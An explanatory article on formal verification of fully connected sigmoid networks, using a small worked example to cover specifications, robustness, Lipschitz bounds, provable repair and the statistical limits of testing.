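# Formal verification and behavioural guarantees for fully connected neural networks

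## What is a sigmoid network, and what would a guarantee about it say?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers. A training program sets those numbers so that the function gives roughly the right outputs on a collection of examples. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that training gives no formal guarantee about how the finished function behaves. Formal verification of neural networks is the branch of computer science that tries to provide one, by proving that the output stays within stated limits for every input in a stated region, including the infinitely many inputs that nobody has tried.

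Fully connected networks with sigmoid units are useful for showing what such a proof involves. They are small and old-fashioned by the standards of 2026, and a person can write one out on a single line. They are still hard to verify, partly because of the shape of the sigmoid curve that each unit computes.

### From one unit to a network

A unit takes some numbers x₁, …, xₙ, multiplies each by a weight, adds the products, and adds one more number, the bias:

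z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

It then passes z through an activation function, which bends the result. Without that bend, any stack of units would collapse into one big weighted sum. The sigmoid is the activation function

σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)),

which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. Its slope has a convenient formula, σ(z)(1 − σ(z)), which *A survey on recently proposed activation functions for Deep Learning* (2022) gives as one reason for the function's popularity. A number p times 1 − p is never more than 1/4, so the slope of σ is never more than 1/4 either, and it reaches that value only at z = 0.

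| z | σ(z) | slope |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | 0.0025 |

The sigmoid curve is almost straight near the middle and almost flat towards the ends, where a unit hardly responds to changes in its inputs. The curve's slope is positive everywhere, so the unit still responds slightly even at the ends.

The rectified linear unit, or ReLU, instead computes max(0, z), which is zero for negative z and z itself for positive z. A ReLU network therefore divides its input space into a finite but enormous number of regions and is exactly linear on each one, whereas a sigmoid network has no such regions. According to the survey *Three Decades of Activations* (2024), the sigmoid was the dominant activation function until ReLU arrived.

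The other common smooth activation, the hyperbolic tangent or tanh, is a rescaled and shifted sigmoid. *Adaptively Customizing Activation Functions for Various Layers* (2021) gives the identity tanh(z) = 2σ(2z) − 1. To turn a tanh unit into a sigmoid unit, one doubles its incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights, and corrects the next layer's biases for the "−1". The network still computes the same function, so a proof about either version also holds for the other.

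A network's units are arranged in layers. The lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) define a layer as a table of weights, a list of biases and an activation function, and a network as a chain of layers in which each layer's output is the next one's input. The network is fully connected if every unit takes a weighted sum of all the outputs of the previous layer. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. The last layer often has no activation function and outputs its weighted sums directly. A network that sorts inputs into classes usually has one output per class, and the largest output determines the class. With only two classes, a single output and a threshold are enough.

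Networks this small are still in use. SNAP, the European Space Agency's software for satellite images, estimates leaf area and related quantities with three-layer networks whose weights are fixed in advance, according to ESA's *Biophysical Processor Algorithm Specifications*. *S2ToolBox Level 2 products* (Weiss, Baret and Jay, 2020) describes the design for the Sentinel-2 satellites. Each network has 11 inputs (eight bands of light and three angles), five hidden sigmoid units of the tanh kind, and one linear output unit, for a total of 66 weights and biases.

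At the Belle II particle detector in Japan, a fully connected network helps determine within microseconds which collisions to record. *Low Latency Neural Networks using Heterogenous Resources on FPGA* (2019) gives its size as 27 inputs, 81 hidden units and two outputs. Liu, Koga and colleagues have since built a deeper replacement that passes its outputs through tanh (*Development of Deep Neural Network First-Level Hardware Track Trigger*, 2025).

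Smooth units are also used in control, where a network steers a machine and a mistake can cause damage. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, verify networks that repeatedly receive a system's state and send it a command; one benchmark controller has three hidden layers of 20 sigmoid units. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (2025) uses tanh in all its experiments because it consistently gave the largest sets of states within which a controller can keep the system.

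### A network small enough to check by hand

Take one input x between −1 and 1 and two hidden sigmoid units. Both have weight 2; one has bias 0 and the other bias −1. The output unit subtracts the second from the first:

y = σ(2x) − σ(2x−1)

Three evaluations give a feel for it.

| x | σ(2x) | σ(2x−1) | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.119 | 0.047 | 0.072 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.269 | 0.231 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.731 | 0.150 |

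The two hidden units trace the same S-curve, one shifted half a unit to the right of the other. Their difference is a low bump that peaks at 0.245 at x = 1/4 and falls symmetrically on both sides. Its lowest value on the interval is therefore the 0.072 in the table, at x = −1, the end farther from the peak. The network's true range on this interval is about 0.072 to 0.245.

Suppose we want to guarantee that y is always greater than 0. For this network the proof takes one line. Since σ is always increasing and 2x is always greater than 2x − 1, the first term always exceeds the second. This proof works only because the weights are so simple. Bollig illustrates this with two small ReLU networks of identical shape. One has weights of 0, 1 and −1 and computes exactly the larger of its two inputs. The other has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. It gives 3.049 on the inputs 3 and 2, and 9.026 on 4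 and 9, but what it computes in general is hard to say. Trained networks look like the second one. The two-unit example is useful because we already know the right answer, so we can judge a general method by how close it comes.

### Specifications and counterexamples

The demand "for every x from −1 to 1, y is greater than 0" is a specification, a precise statement that for every input in a given set, the output lies in a given set. *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes a specification as a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the output. A counterexample is an input that meets the first condition but whose output breaks the second. The specification y > 0 has no counterexample, but the stricter y > 0.1 on the same interval has one at x = −1, where the output is 0.072.

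Verification tools check whether any input violates the specification. The common file format for specifications is VNN-LIB, and *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a query as a list of conditions together with the question whether any input satisfies them all. For the two-unit network, the conditions would be x ≥ −1, x ≤ 1 and y ≤ 0. If the tool shows that no input satisfies all three, it has proved the specification. If it finds such an input, that input is a counterexample. The person writing the query has to negate the specification by hand, which *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) describes as a drawback. Mistakes are easy to make. If the query used y < 0 instead of y ≤ 0, a network whose lowest output is exactly 0 would wrongly pass.

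A counterexample is easier to check than a claim that none exists, because anyone can run the network on the counterexample, whereas the claim covers infinitely many inputs. The rules of VNN-COMP, the yearly competition for neural network verification tools, reflect this difference. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that when tools disagree, the tool that reports a violation must prove it by supplying an input, and the organisers run the network on that input themselves.

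We would like to specify that an image classifier labels dogs as dogs and cats as cats, but nobody can define mathematically which pictures show a dog. Bollig remarks that if we could, we would probably not need the network. Most work therefore uses a weaker specification, usually local robustness, which requires all inputs within a set distance of one given input to receive the same classification.

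The two-unit network becomes a classifier if outputs above 0.2 count as "high" and the rest as "low". The input x = 0 has output y = 0.231, so it is "high". Every input within a distance of 0.2 is also "high", since the lowest output in that range is 0.2035, at x = −0.2. Local robustness therefore holds at that distance. It fails at a distance of 0.3, where x = −0.3 is a counterexample because its output is 0.186, which is "low". The classifier can be locally robust at x = 0 even if "high" is the wrong label for that input.

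### Margin and Lipschitz constant

The margin of a true specification is how far the worst output over the input set is from violating it. Margins can differ greatly. On the interval from −1 to 1, the margin is 0.072 for y > 0 but only 0.0018 for y > 0.07. For local robustness at distance 0.2, it is 0.0035. Verifiers work with estimates of the output, so one whose estimate is off by 0.01 can still prove a specification with a margin of 0.072, but not one with a margin of 0.0018. A larger margin also helps with rounding, since Roy and colleagues note that many tools reason about exact real numbers while the deployed network computes with rounded ones.

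A Lipschitz constant is an upper limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. The slope of y is 2σ′(2x) − 2σ′(2x−1), where σ′ is the slope of σ. Each term lies between 0 and 1/2, so their difference lies between −1/2 and 1/2, and 0.5 is a valid Lipschitz constant. The smallest valid constant on the interval is about 0.185, the steepest slope there, which occurs near x = −0.43. Given the output at one input, either constant limits what the output can be at nearby inputs. Since y is 0.231 at x = 0, a constant of 0.5 rules out any output of 0 or below for inputs within 0.46 of 0, and the smaller constant rules it out over a wider range.

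A Lipschitz constant of 0.5 also guarantees that any two inputs 0.1 apart have outputs that differ by at most 0.05. This is a form of global robustness, which *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes from local robustness because it relates two runs of the network and has no single reference input.

### What a verifier may answer

A verifier, the program that attempts the proof, can prove the guarantee, find a counterexample, or return an inconclusive result. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) codes these outcomes as 1, −1 and 0, respectively.

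A verifier is sound if it never reports a false specification as proved. A program would be unsound if it evaluated the two-unit network at x = 0 and x = 1, got 0.231 and 0.150, and concluded from those two values that y > 0.1 holds on the whole interval. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) uses a stricter definition of soundness that also forbids false counterexamples. In practice, a false counterexample does less harm than a false proof, because running the network on it exposes the error.

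A verifier is complete if it always ends with a proof or a counterexample. A verifier that answers "inconclusive" to everything is sound, because it never makes a false claim, but it is not complete. A more realistic incomplete verifier might correctly calculate that y is greater than −0.6 on the interval, which leaves the specification y > 0 undecided. Akinwande and colleagues describe the fast methods behind current tools as producing bounds that are sound but can be too loose to show whether a specification holds. For sigmoid networks, Isac and colleagues knew of no algorithm guaranteed to finish with a correct answer, and whether one can exist depends on an open problem in logic.

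### Passing tests, failing rarely, never failing

People make three different claims about networks that are easy to confuse. Suppose a customer needs the two-unit network's output to exceed 0.1 for every x from −1 to 1.

An engineer tests the network at x = −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 and gets 0.150, 0.231, 0.231 and 0.150. All four outputs meet the specification, but the network violates it at every x from −1 up to about −0.79. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) argues for proof on the grounds that a test checks only one input and leaves the rest of the admissible set unchecked.

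A guarantee that a network rarely fails on inputs drawn from a particular distribution covers inputs that nobody has tried, but it holds only for that distribution. If every x between −1 and 1 is equally likely, the network fails about 10% of the time. If the inputs instead follow a bell curve around 0 with a standard deviation of 0.3, cut off at −1 and 1, the same network fails the same specification about 0.4% of the time. If a customer's inputs drift towards −1 after delivery, the failure rate will be far higher than either figure.

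"It never fails in this region" involves no probabilities. One bad input refutes it, however unlikely that input is, so it is the right kind of claim when an adversary may choose the inputs. The claim is false for y > 0.1 on the full interval. It becomes true if the region shrinks to x between −0.7 and 1, or if the requirement is loosened back to y > 0.

The guarantee applies only inside the region. A proof for x from −1 to 1 does not cover x = −5, where this network's output is still positive but has shrunk to about 0.00003. Anyone who relies on such a proof therefore also needs to check that each input lies inside the region. The satellite software has such a check, although no proof goes with it. Weiss and colleagues divide the input space into a grid, mark the cells that their training data cover, and flag any measurement outside those cells.

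## Why does training not settle what the network does on new inputs?

Training compares the network's output with the desired output only at the training examples. Between those examples, the output can follow any shape that a sum of sigmoid curves can take, and with enough hidden units such a sum can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired.

### Universal approximation

For networks with one input, the universal approximation theorem is that, given any continuous function f on a closed interval and any tolerance ε greater than 0, there is a network with one hidden layer of sigmoid units and a linear output that stays within ε of f(x) at every x in the interval. George Cybenko proved the theorem for sigmoid units in 1989, and Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved a similar result the same year.

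Cybenko's proof does not give the number of units needed, but a later proof by Costarelli and Spigler does. *Formal Analysis of the Sigmoid Function* (Bryant, Woodcock and Foster, 2025) formalises the later proof in Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every inference. The proof approximates f with a staircase. A unit σ(w(x − c)) with a large weight w is close to 0 to the left of c and close to 1 to the right, so it acts as a step. The steps are placed at evenly spaced points, each with a height equal to the change in f since the previous point, so their sum follows f. Closer spacing makes the staircase finer, and a larger w makes each step sharper.

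Bryant and colleagues give an example of approximating the function |x − 0.3| + 0.3 sin(6πx) + 0.2x(1 − x) on the interval from 0 to 1. Their method uses about 6,900 hidden units with weights of about 61,000 to stay within 0.01 of the function. A network of this size is sufficient, but a smaller one might also work.

People usually cite the universal approximation theorem as a reason to trust neural networks with difficult functions, but it also implies that examples cannot determine which function a network computes. Two continuous curves can pass through all the examples and differ everywhere else, and by the theorem, each curve has a network that approximates it as closely as one likes. *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators* (2025) proves a version for networks that compute with rounded numbers, so the problem does not depend on exact arithmetic.

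The theorem puts no limit on the number of hidden units, and a network with only five cannot approximate every curve. But very few hidden units are enough to produce a dangerous deviation.

### A spike between the examples

Give the running example two more hidden units and subtract their difference from the output:

y = σ(2x) − σ(2x−1) − [σ(K(x − 0.300)) − σ(K(x − 0.301))], with K = 100,000

This is still an ordinary fully connected sigmoid network. Its four hidden units have weights 2, 2, 100,000 and 100,000 and biases 0, −1, −30,000 and −30,100. The output weights are 1, −1, −1 and 1.

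Both new units output almost exactly 0 to the left of 0.300 and almost exactly 1 to the right of 0.301, so their difference is almost 0 in both regions. Between the two points, the first unit outputs close to 1 and the second close to 0, so their difference is close to 1 and the network's output drops by that amount.

| x | y with two units | y with four units |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.150 | 0.150 |
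| 0 | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| 0.299 | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| 0.3005 | 0.244 | −0.756 |
| 0.302 | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| 0.5 | 0.231 | 0.231 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

The specification y > 0 holds for the two-unit network but not for this one. At inputs more than 0.0005 outside the window, the two networks differ by less than 10^(−21), far less than the rounding error of an ordinary computer. If every training example lies in that region, both networks have the same training error, so minimising that error alone does not favour either one, though a penalty on large weights would distinguish them. The construction works for any finite list of examples, because a large enough K makes the window fit in a gap between two of them. Random tests are unlikely to land in the window, which covers 0.05% of the interval.

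Two ReLU networks can agree exactly on some inputs and still differ on others. In *Certified Mechanistic Edits*, Uddin, Mazumder and Mridha (2026) use three ReLU units to build a tent-shaped function that is exactly zero outside a narrow band. They study edits that switch off some hidden units to remove one of a network's two skills. They prove that for any finite set of test inputs, some edited network passes every test but still has the skill in an arbitrarily small region.

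These spikes were built deliberately, but training can also produce them by itself. Uddin and colleagues searched for them in small trained networks, 80 for each number of inputs from two to five. They found none among the networks with two or three inputs and three among the 160 with four or five. Each of the three passed a full grid of tests and 1,000 random ones, but an exact solver then found an input at which the skill survived. Two million further random inputs all missed the surviving region, which puts its size below about 1.5 millionths of the input space. Three cases in networks this small do not establish how often this happens in larger ones.

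### What equally good networks disagree about

A milder form of the same freedom is common. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues called it underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many different networks that do equally well on held-out data, meaning data from the same source as the training examples but not used in training. They found that arbitrary training choices that made no difference to held-out performance could substantially affect how networks behaved on data from other sources.

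Later work tried to measure what training leaves unsettled. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) counts the ways of fitting the training data that give different predictions on data from another source. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) studies a prostate cancer risk model and looks for places where its predictions fall where clinicians expect them to rise, or the reverse. Held-out accuracy does not directly test for these mismatches.

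A network can fit its training data closely and still have the wrong slope. In *Provable Gradient Editing of Deep Neural Networks*, Tao and Thakur (2025) trained a ReLU network on both the values and the slopes of f(x) = sin x − x cos x, whose slope at x always lies between −x and x. The network matched the values and slopes closely, but its slope fell outside these limits in 4.3% of cases. Their editing method then adjusted the weights and reduced the measured violations to zero, although its guarantee covers only the inputs chosen for the edit.

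### Far from the data

A sigmoid network needs a steep unit to do something unexpected between training examples, but not beyond the last one. Suppose we add one unit, σ(10x − 30), with output weight 1, to the earlier two-unit network. The largest weight is then only 10. For x between −1 and 1, the new unit changes the output by at most about 0.000000002, so data from the original interval could not realistically be used to distinguish the two networks. At x = 4, however, the original network gives 0.0006 and the modified one gives 1.0005.

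The general cause is saturation. As an input moves far away, each sigmoid unit that depends on it reaches the flat end of its curve, close to 0 or 1. The output of a network with one hidden layer therefore settles at a constant, and a classifier's label usually stops changing. That constant depends on the output weights of the units that have switched on, and the training examples may have constrained those weights only in other combinations. The prediction levels off even if the true quantity keeps rising outside the data. A ReLU network's prediction would continue in a straight line, which may be just as wrong.

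Saturation does guarantee limits on the output. Each hidden unit stays between 0 and 1, so the two-unit network's output lies between −1 and 1 for every real x. The output weights and bias alone determine similar limits for any sigmoid network with a linear output. These limits are usually too wide to prove anything useful, but they hold however far the input is from the data. ReLU networks have no such limits in general.

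### Correcting one output moves the others

If somebody finds a bad output, they can add that input to the training examples and train the network further. In a fully connected sigmoid network, it is hard to correct that output without changing others, because every hidden unit responds at least slightly to every input.

Suppose the customer who wanted y > 0.1 finds that the two-unit network gives 0.072 at x = −1. Changing the second hidden unit's bias from −1 to −2 fixes this violation.

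| x | y before | y after | change |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.072 | 0.101 | +0.029 |
| 0 | 0.231 | 0.381 | +0.150 |
| 1 | 0.150 | 0.381 | +0.231 |

The output at x = 1 moves almost eight times as far as the output at x = −1, which was the one that needed correcting. At x = −1 the second unit is near the flat end of its curve, so only a large change in the bias has any effect there. At x = 0 and x = 1 the unit is on the steep part of its curve, and the same change has a large effect. With the earlier threshold of 0.2, the correction also has the unintended effect of switching the input x = 1 from "low" to "high".

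Researchers call this catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting, and McCloskey and Cohen described it in 1989. *Overcoming Catastrophic Interference in Online Reinforcement Learning with Dynamic Self-Organizing Maps* (2019) blames updates that change too many weights and so generalise too globally. For small updates there is a simple formula, which *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Streaming Generative and Predictive Learning via Stateful Replay* (2025) sets out. Let R be the error on the old examples, θ the list of all weights, and −ηd a small change to them, where η is the step size. Then

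R(θ − ηd) ≈ R(θ) − η⟨∇R(θ), d⟩

where ∇R(θ) is the gradient, the list of slopes of R with respect to each weight, and the angle brackets multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the products. In ordinary training on new examples, d is the gradient of the new error. If the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, the update helps on the old examples as well, and if they point in opposing directions it hurts. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Learning via Algorithmic Stability* (2026) extends this to a whole training run, with a limit on the forgetting that depends on the sum of these products over all the steps and on the squared step sizes.

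The formula is of little use for a network that has already learned the old examples well, because ∇R is then close to zero. Forgetting then depends on how sharply the old error curves upwards in the direction of the update. *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) finds that updates for a new task tend to line up with the directions of sharpest curvature, which makes the forgetting about a thousand times worse. Random updates did almost no harm, so the movement of the weights alone does not explain the damage.

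The side effects of corrections also accumulate. *REPAIR* (2025) tests repeated factual corrections on DeepSeek-R1-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, and measures how well the model keeps its answers to unrelated questions, with 1 as the best score. With plain fine-tuning (further training on the corrections alone), the score fell from 0.95 after one correction to 0.46 after 30 and 0.09 after 1,000. The paper's own method did much better, but its score was still only 0.61 after 1,000.

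### Repair with a proof

Since changing the bias was a poor repair for the two-unit network, one could look for the smallest change that makes y > 0.1 on the whole interval. This is easy if only the output layer may change, because the output is a weighted sum of the hidden units' values. The smallest fix, measured by the total of the changes, is to add slightly more than 0.028 to the output bias. This raises every output by the same amount, which brings the lowest one, at x = −1, above 0.1. It also raises the output at x = −0.3 from 0.186 to about 0.214, so the label there flips from "low" to "high".

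Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, make the same calculation possible for any layer by using two copies of the network. The first copy stays fixed and determines whether each ReLU unit is on or off and which tangent line replaces each sigmoid unit's curve. The second copy uses these settings to compute the output, and only its weights may change. The output then depends exactly linearly on changes to any single layer of the second copy, so linear programming, a standard optimisation method, finds the smallest change to that layer that corrects all the listed inputs, or proves that none exists. The repaired network has a different form from the original, with two copies in place of one.

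The method works with any activation function, including the sigmoid, when the list of inputs is finite. To cover infinitely many inputs, it needs the linear regions of a ReLU network, because an output that is correct at a region's corners is correct everywhere inside it.

Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired a fully connected ReLU network with 88,010 weights and biases that reads handwritten digits. The network classified 96.5% of clean test images correctly but only about 20% of images with artificial fog. They took up to 100 clean images and required the right answer along the entire line from each image to its foggy version, which covers every intermediate density of fog. The repair always succeeded, and accuracy on clean test images fell by less than 6 percentage points. Fine-tuning on points sampled from the same lines reduced that accuracy by up to 56 points, although other settings often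 did far better, and it gave no guarantee for the points between the samples. Because the network uses the same weights for every input, a correction can cause errors on other inputs, but it can also improve results on similar ones. In one of the repairs with all 100 lines, accuracy on foggy images outside the repair set rose from 19.5% to 65.5%.

Later repair tools preserve the network's architecture. Tao, Nawas and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-Preserving Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, keep each listed input on a single linear piece of every activation function, so their method cannot handle functions without linear pieces, such as the sigmoid. Tao and Thakur (2024), in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, removed that restriction, and their method covers sigmoid and tanh layers. They bound each layer's output, for all inputs in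 a region, with formulas in the new weights, then use linear programming to find a small change to the weights that brings the bounds inside the specification. The method solved all 423 problems taken from the 2022 verification competition, each a network with one property that it violated. The two alternatives they built for comparison solved 185 and 117.

Two 2026 papers apply the idea to fairness and to language. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (Ma, Xuan et al., 2026) repairs classifiers whose decision changes when only a sensitive attribute such as gender or age changes. Its guarantee covers all the variants of each person in the repair set. The guarantee does not extend to the entire input space, but unfairness there fell by 93% on average, compared with 73% for the best earlier method. *WARP* (Hsu, Chen et al., 2026) repairs an inner layer of a transformer, the type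 of network behind current language models. It calculates the repair with a linear approximation and then checks the repaired network itself. In the paper's experiments, ordinary fine-tuning of the full layer corrected every listed input but did worst of all the methods on new attacks.

Repair is harder in principle than verification, because a tool has to find weights for which every input passes, rather than check one given set of weights. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) classifies deciding whether a small repair exists as a "there exist weights such that for all inputs" problem, and conjectures that it is as hard as any problem of that form. A successful repair guarantees the network's behaviour only on the specified inputs. On other inputs, engineers measure the damage with test data, as they would after ordinary training.

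### Why trained networks usually work anyway

Networks are plainly useful on new inputs. The digit reader was right on 96.5% of 10,000 images that were not used in training. This may seem to conflict with the claim that training does not settle what a network does between the examples.

Part of the explanation is that training favours some of the networks that fit the examples over others, a preference called implicit bias. Gradient descent, the usual method, starts from small weights and changes them in small steps, and it reaches some solutions far more easily than others. The clearest theorem is about a single unit that separates two classes. If a straight line can separate the examples, gradient descent with the usual logistic loss gradually turns the unit's boundary towards the line with the widest gap on either side, although the loss has no explicit term for the gap. For deep networks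 the theory is less complete and often assumes extremely wide layers or unlimited training time.

A rough calculation shows how strongly this works against the spike. Suppose the loss is half the squared error, the output is off by at most 1, the unit's output weight is 1 and x lies between −1 and 1. The slope of σ is at most 1/4, so one step changes the unit's incoming weight by at most a quarter of the step size. With a step size of 0.1, the weight would need at least four million steps in the same direction to reach 100,000. It would stall long before that, because once it has reached 1,000, the slope at an example 0.1 from the unit's midpoint is about 10^(−43), too small for the example to move the weight.

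So there is good reason to expect a trained network to be mostly smooth and mostly right on inputs that resemble its examples, but this describes only its average behaviour. If every x between −1 and 1 is equally likely, the spiked network's mean squared difference from the original is about 0.0005, while its largest difference is about 1. A limit on average error alone can therefore hold for both networks. The average also applies only to inputs from one source, and the digit reader's average no longer held when fog was added to its images.

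The theory of implicit bias also describes where training tends to go, but a user receives only a finished list of weights. Somebody may have edited the weights after training, or training may have ended in one of the rare bad cases that Uddin and colleagues found. But the user can inspect the weights directly. The spike's output falls by 1 over a distance of about 0.001, which requires an average slope of about 1,000. The two-unit network's weights imply a Lipschitz constant of 0.5, so its output cannot contain such a spike. Some designers build this kind of limit into the network before training.

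## How much can testing establish?

Most engineers check a finished network by running it on many inputs and looking at the outputs. Statistics puts exact limits on what they can conclude from this.

### What a clean run of tests is worth

Suppose a tester picks n inputs at random, independently of one another, and the network passes on all of them. If the network fails on a fraction p of such inputs, the chance of this clean run is (1 − p)^n. A large p would make the clean run very unlikely, so the tester looks for the p at which the chance drops to 5%:

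(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

When a network passes all n tests, statisticians call 3/n the 95% upper limit on its failure rate. A network with a higher failure rate would pass all n tests less than 5% of the time. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when the failure rate p is small. A thousand tests without a failure give a limit of 0.3%, and a limit of one in a billion takes about three billion.

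The spiked network fails on about 0.05% of the inputs from −1 to 1, because its output drops below 0 only for inputs between 0.300 and 0.301. A thousand random tests all miss this window with probability 0.9995^1000, or about 0.61. A 95% chance of hitting it at least once requires about 6,000 tests. If a thousand tests all pass, the limit of 0.3% on the failure rate is correct for this network, but treating that limit as zero would be a mistake.

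### Failure rates too low to measure

Aviation authorities have long asked for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years from a single critical system, and each aircraft has many.

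Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, also from 1993, calculates how long it would take to confirm a rate like this by testing. It assumes that a control program receives K inputs per second and fails on each with the same small probability p, so the chance of at least one failure in t seconds is 1 − (1 − p)^(Kt). For a program with ten inputs a second, a failure probability of 10^(−9) over a ten-hour flight requires p to be about 2.8 × 10^(−15). A program that just meets this requirement would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before failing. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average, and would provide very little data for estimating the failure rate.

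The expected test time is proportional to the time per test and to the number of inputs the system receives during a mission. Butler and Finelli assume a tenth of a second per test, and at that speed a system that receives one input a day needs only 1.32 years of testing. They do not think this helps much, because real-time systems receive inputs quickly and someone has to judge every answer.

Small neural networks are unusually easy to test. A processor can run a network with a few dozen units about a million times a second, and can also check each answer against a specification such as y > 0. The flight example needs about 1.1 × 10^15 clean tests for a 95% limit, which a thousand such processors could run in less than two weeks. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, revisited their argument and made a similar point about software in general. Faster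 computers had made very long tests affordable, so more of the remaining doubt concerned the test equipment and the method for deciding which answers are correct. They also denied having set a fixed ceiling, such as a failure probability of 10^(−4), as some readers had assumed. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing its owner can pay for.

In their 1993 paper, they also consider what a test without failures implies about future reliability. If an observer starts with no opinion about the failure rate and sees t hours without a failure, there is a 50:50 chance that the next t hours will also be free of failures. A thousand failure-free hours are therefore little evidence that the next million will be failure-free. An observer who starts with a stronger belief can reach a stronger conclusion, but most of the confidence then comes from that belief. In one of their examples,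 an observer who can test for only a thousand hours but wants even odds of a million failure-free hours has to more or less believe from the start that the system will achieve them.

Fixing the failures found in testing does not solve this problem. The faults that cause frequent failures show up first, and the ones that rarely cause failures remain. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so they see no way to be confident in the fix except another long run without failures. This is especially true of a fully connected sigmoid network, where changing the weights to correct one output changes nearly all the others, so the count of clean tests should restart from zero after retraining.

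### Tests have to resemble use

The limit 3/n holds only if the tests come from the same distribution as the inputs the network will receive in use. Suppose the spiked network reads a sensor whose values are normally distributed around 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.01. About 4% of its inputs then fall in the window. A tester who drew 6,000 inputs uniformly from the whole interval would probably find the spike, but would estimate the failure rate at about 0.05%, which is 80 times too low. Littlewood and Strigini note that the reliability of the same operating system differs greatly between sites, and that nobody knew how to convert a figure measured in one environment into a figure for another.

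The tests also have to be independent. A network that steers a vehicle receives many nearly identical inputs in a row, so an hour of driving contains far fewer independent tests than inputs.

### Why a grid does not scale

A tester can space inputs evenly instead of drawing them at random. On the spiked network, 2,000 evenly spaced tests are 0.001 apart, which is the width of the window, so one of them lands inside it. But the tester has to know how fine the grid should be, and the number of points multiplies with every additional input. Ten levels for each of ten inputs make 10^10 points. The original trigger network at the Belle II detector has 27 inputs, so even a coarse grid of ten levels per input has 10^27 points, and a computer that tests a million points a second would need about 30 trillion years.

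Random testing does not have this problem, since the limit 3/n is the same however many inputs the network has. But with many inputs, a small failure rate can correspond to a wide failing region. After 3,000 clean random tests, the limit is 0.1%. With one input, a failing region of that size covers a thousandth of the range, but with ten inputs it can be a cube that spans half the range of every input, because 0.5^10 is about 0.001.

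### When a few tests amount to a proof

A finite number of tests can prove a specification if the tester also knows a Lipschitz constant, which bounds how fast the output can change. For the two-unit network, y = σ(2x) − σ(2x−1), a quick way to get one is to add up a bound for each path from input to output. The bound for a path is the product of the sizes of its weights and 1/4, the steepest slope of the sigmoid. Each of the two paths contributes 2 × 1/4 × 1 = 0.5, so the constant is 1.

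Testing 13 points is enough to prove that y is greater than 0 on the whole interval from −1 to 1. The points are the midpoints of 13 equal cells, so every x is within 1/13, or 0.0769, of a midpoint, and its output is at most 0.0769 below the output there. The lowest of the 13 outputs is 0.0814, at x = −0.923, which is greater than the possible drop. With 12 cells the proof just fails, because the lowest output is 0.0823 and the possible drop is 0.0833.

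A smaller constant reduces the number of tests.

| Lipschitz constant | how to get it | tests needed to prove y > 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | add up the paths | 13 |
| 0.5 | use the fact that the two slopes have opposite signs | 6 |
| 0.185 | find the steepest slope on the interval | 1 |

With the smallest constant, one test at x = 0 is enough. The output there is 0.231, and it cannot drop by more than 0.185 between that point and either end of the interval. But someone has to prove that 0.185 is a valid constant, and that proof must again cover every x in the interval.

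The spiked network gives the same 13 outputs because none of the tests is near its window. But its two extra units have weights of 100,000, and each adds 25,000 to the sum over paths, so the computed constant rises from 1 to about 50,000 and the 13 tests no longer prove anything. A proof would need about 700,000 tests, some of which would land in the window and reveal the violation.

A sigmoid network is easier to validate than ordinary software in one respect. Littlewood and Strigini list sudden jumps in output after small changes in input among the main difficulties of software, because they prevent testers from assuming anything about the inputs between two tests. A sigmoid network always has a finite Lipschitz constant, which limits how much its output can change between tests, and anyone with the weights can compute a valid bound on it. The method still requires a grid of tests, about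 138 billion for ten inputs with 13 cells each, and in larger networks the bound computed by summing over paths is usually far too high to be useful.

### Aiming tests by coverage

If blind testing needs so many inputs, it makes sense to choose them more carefully. Programmers often measure how much of a program's code their tests execute, but this measure is useless for a neural network because almost any input runs all the code. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) instead proposed neuron coverage, the share of units whose output exceeds a chosen threshold on at least one test. In most of the systems studied, a single random input executed 100% of the code but activated less than 10% of the units.

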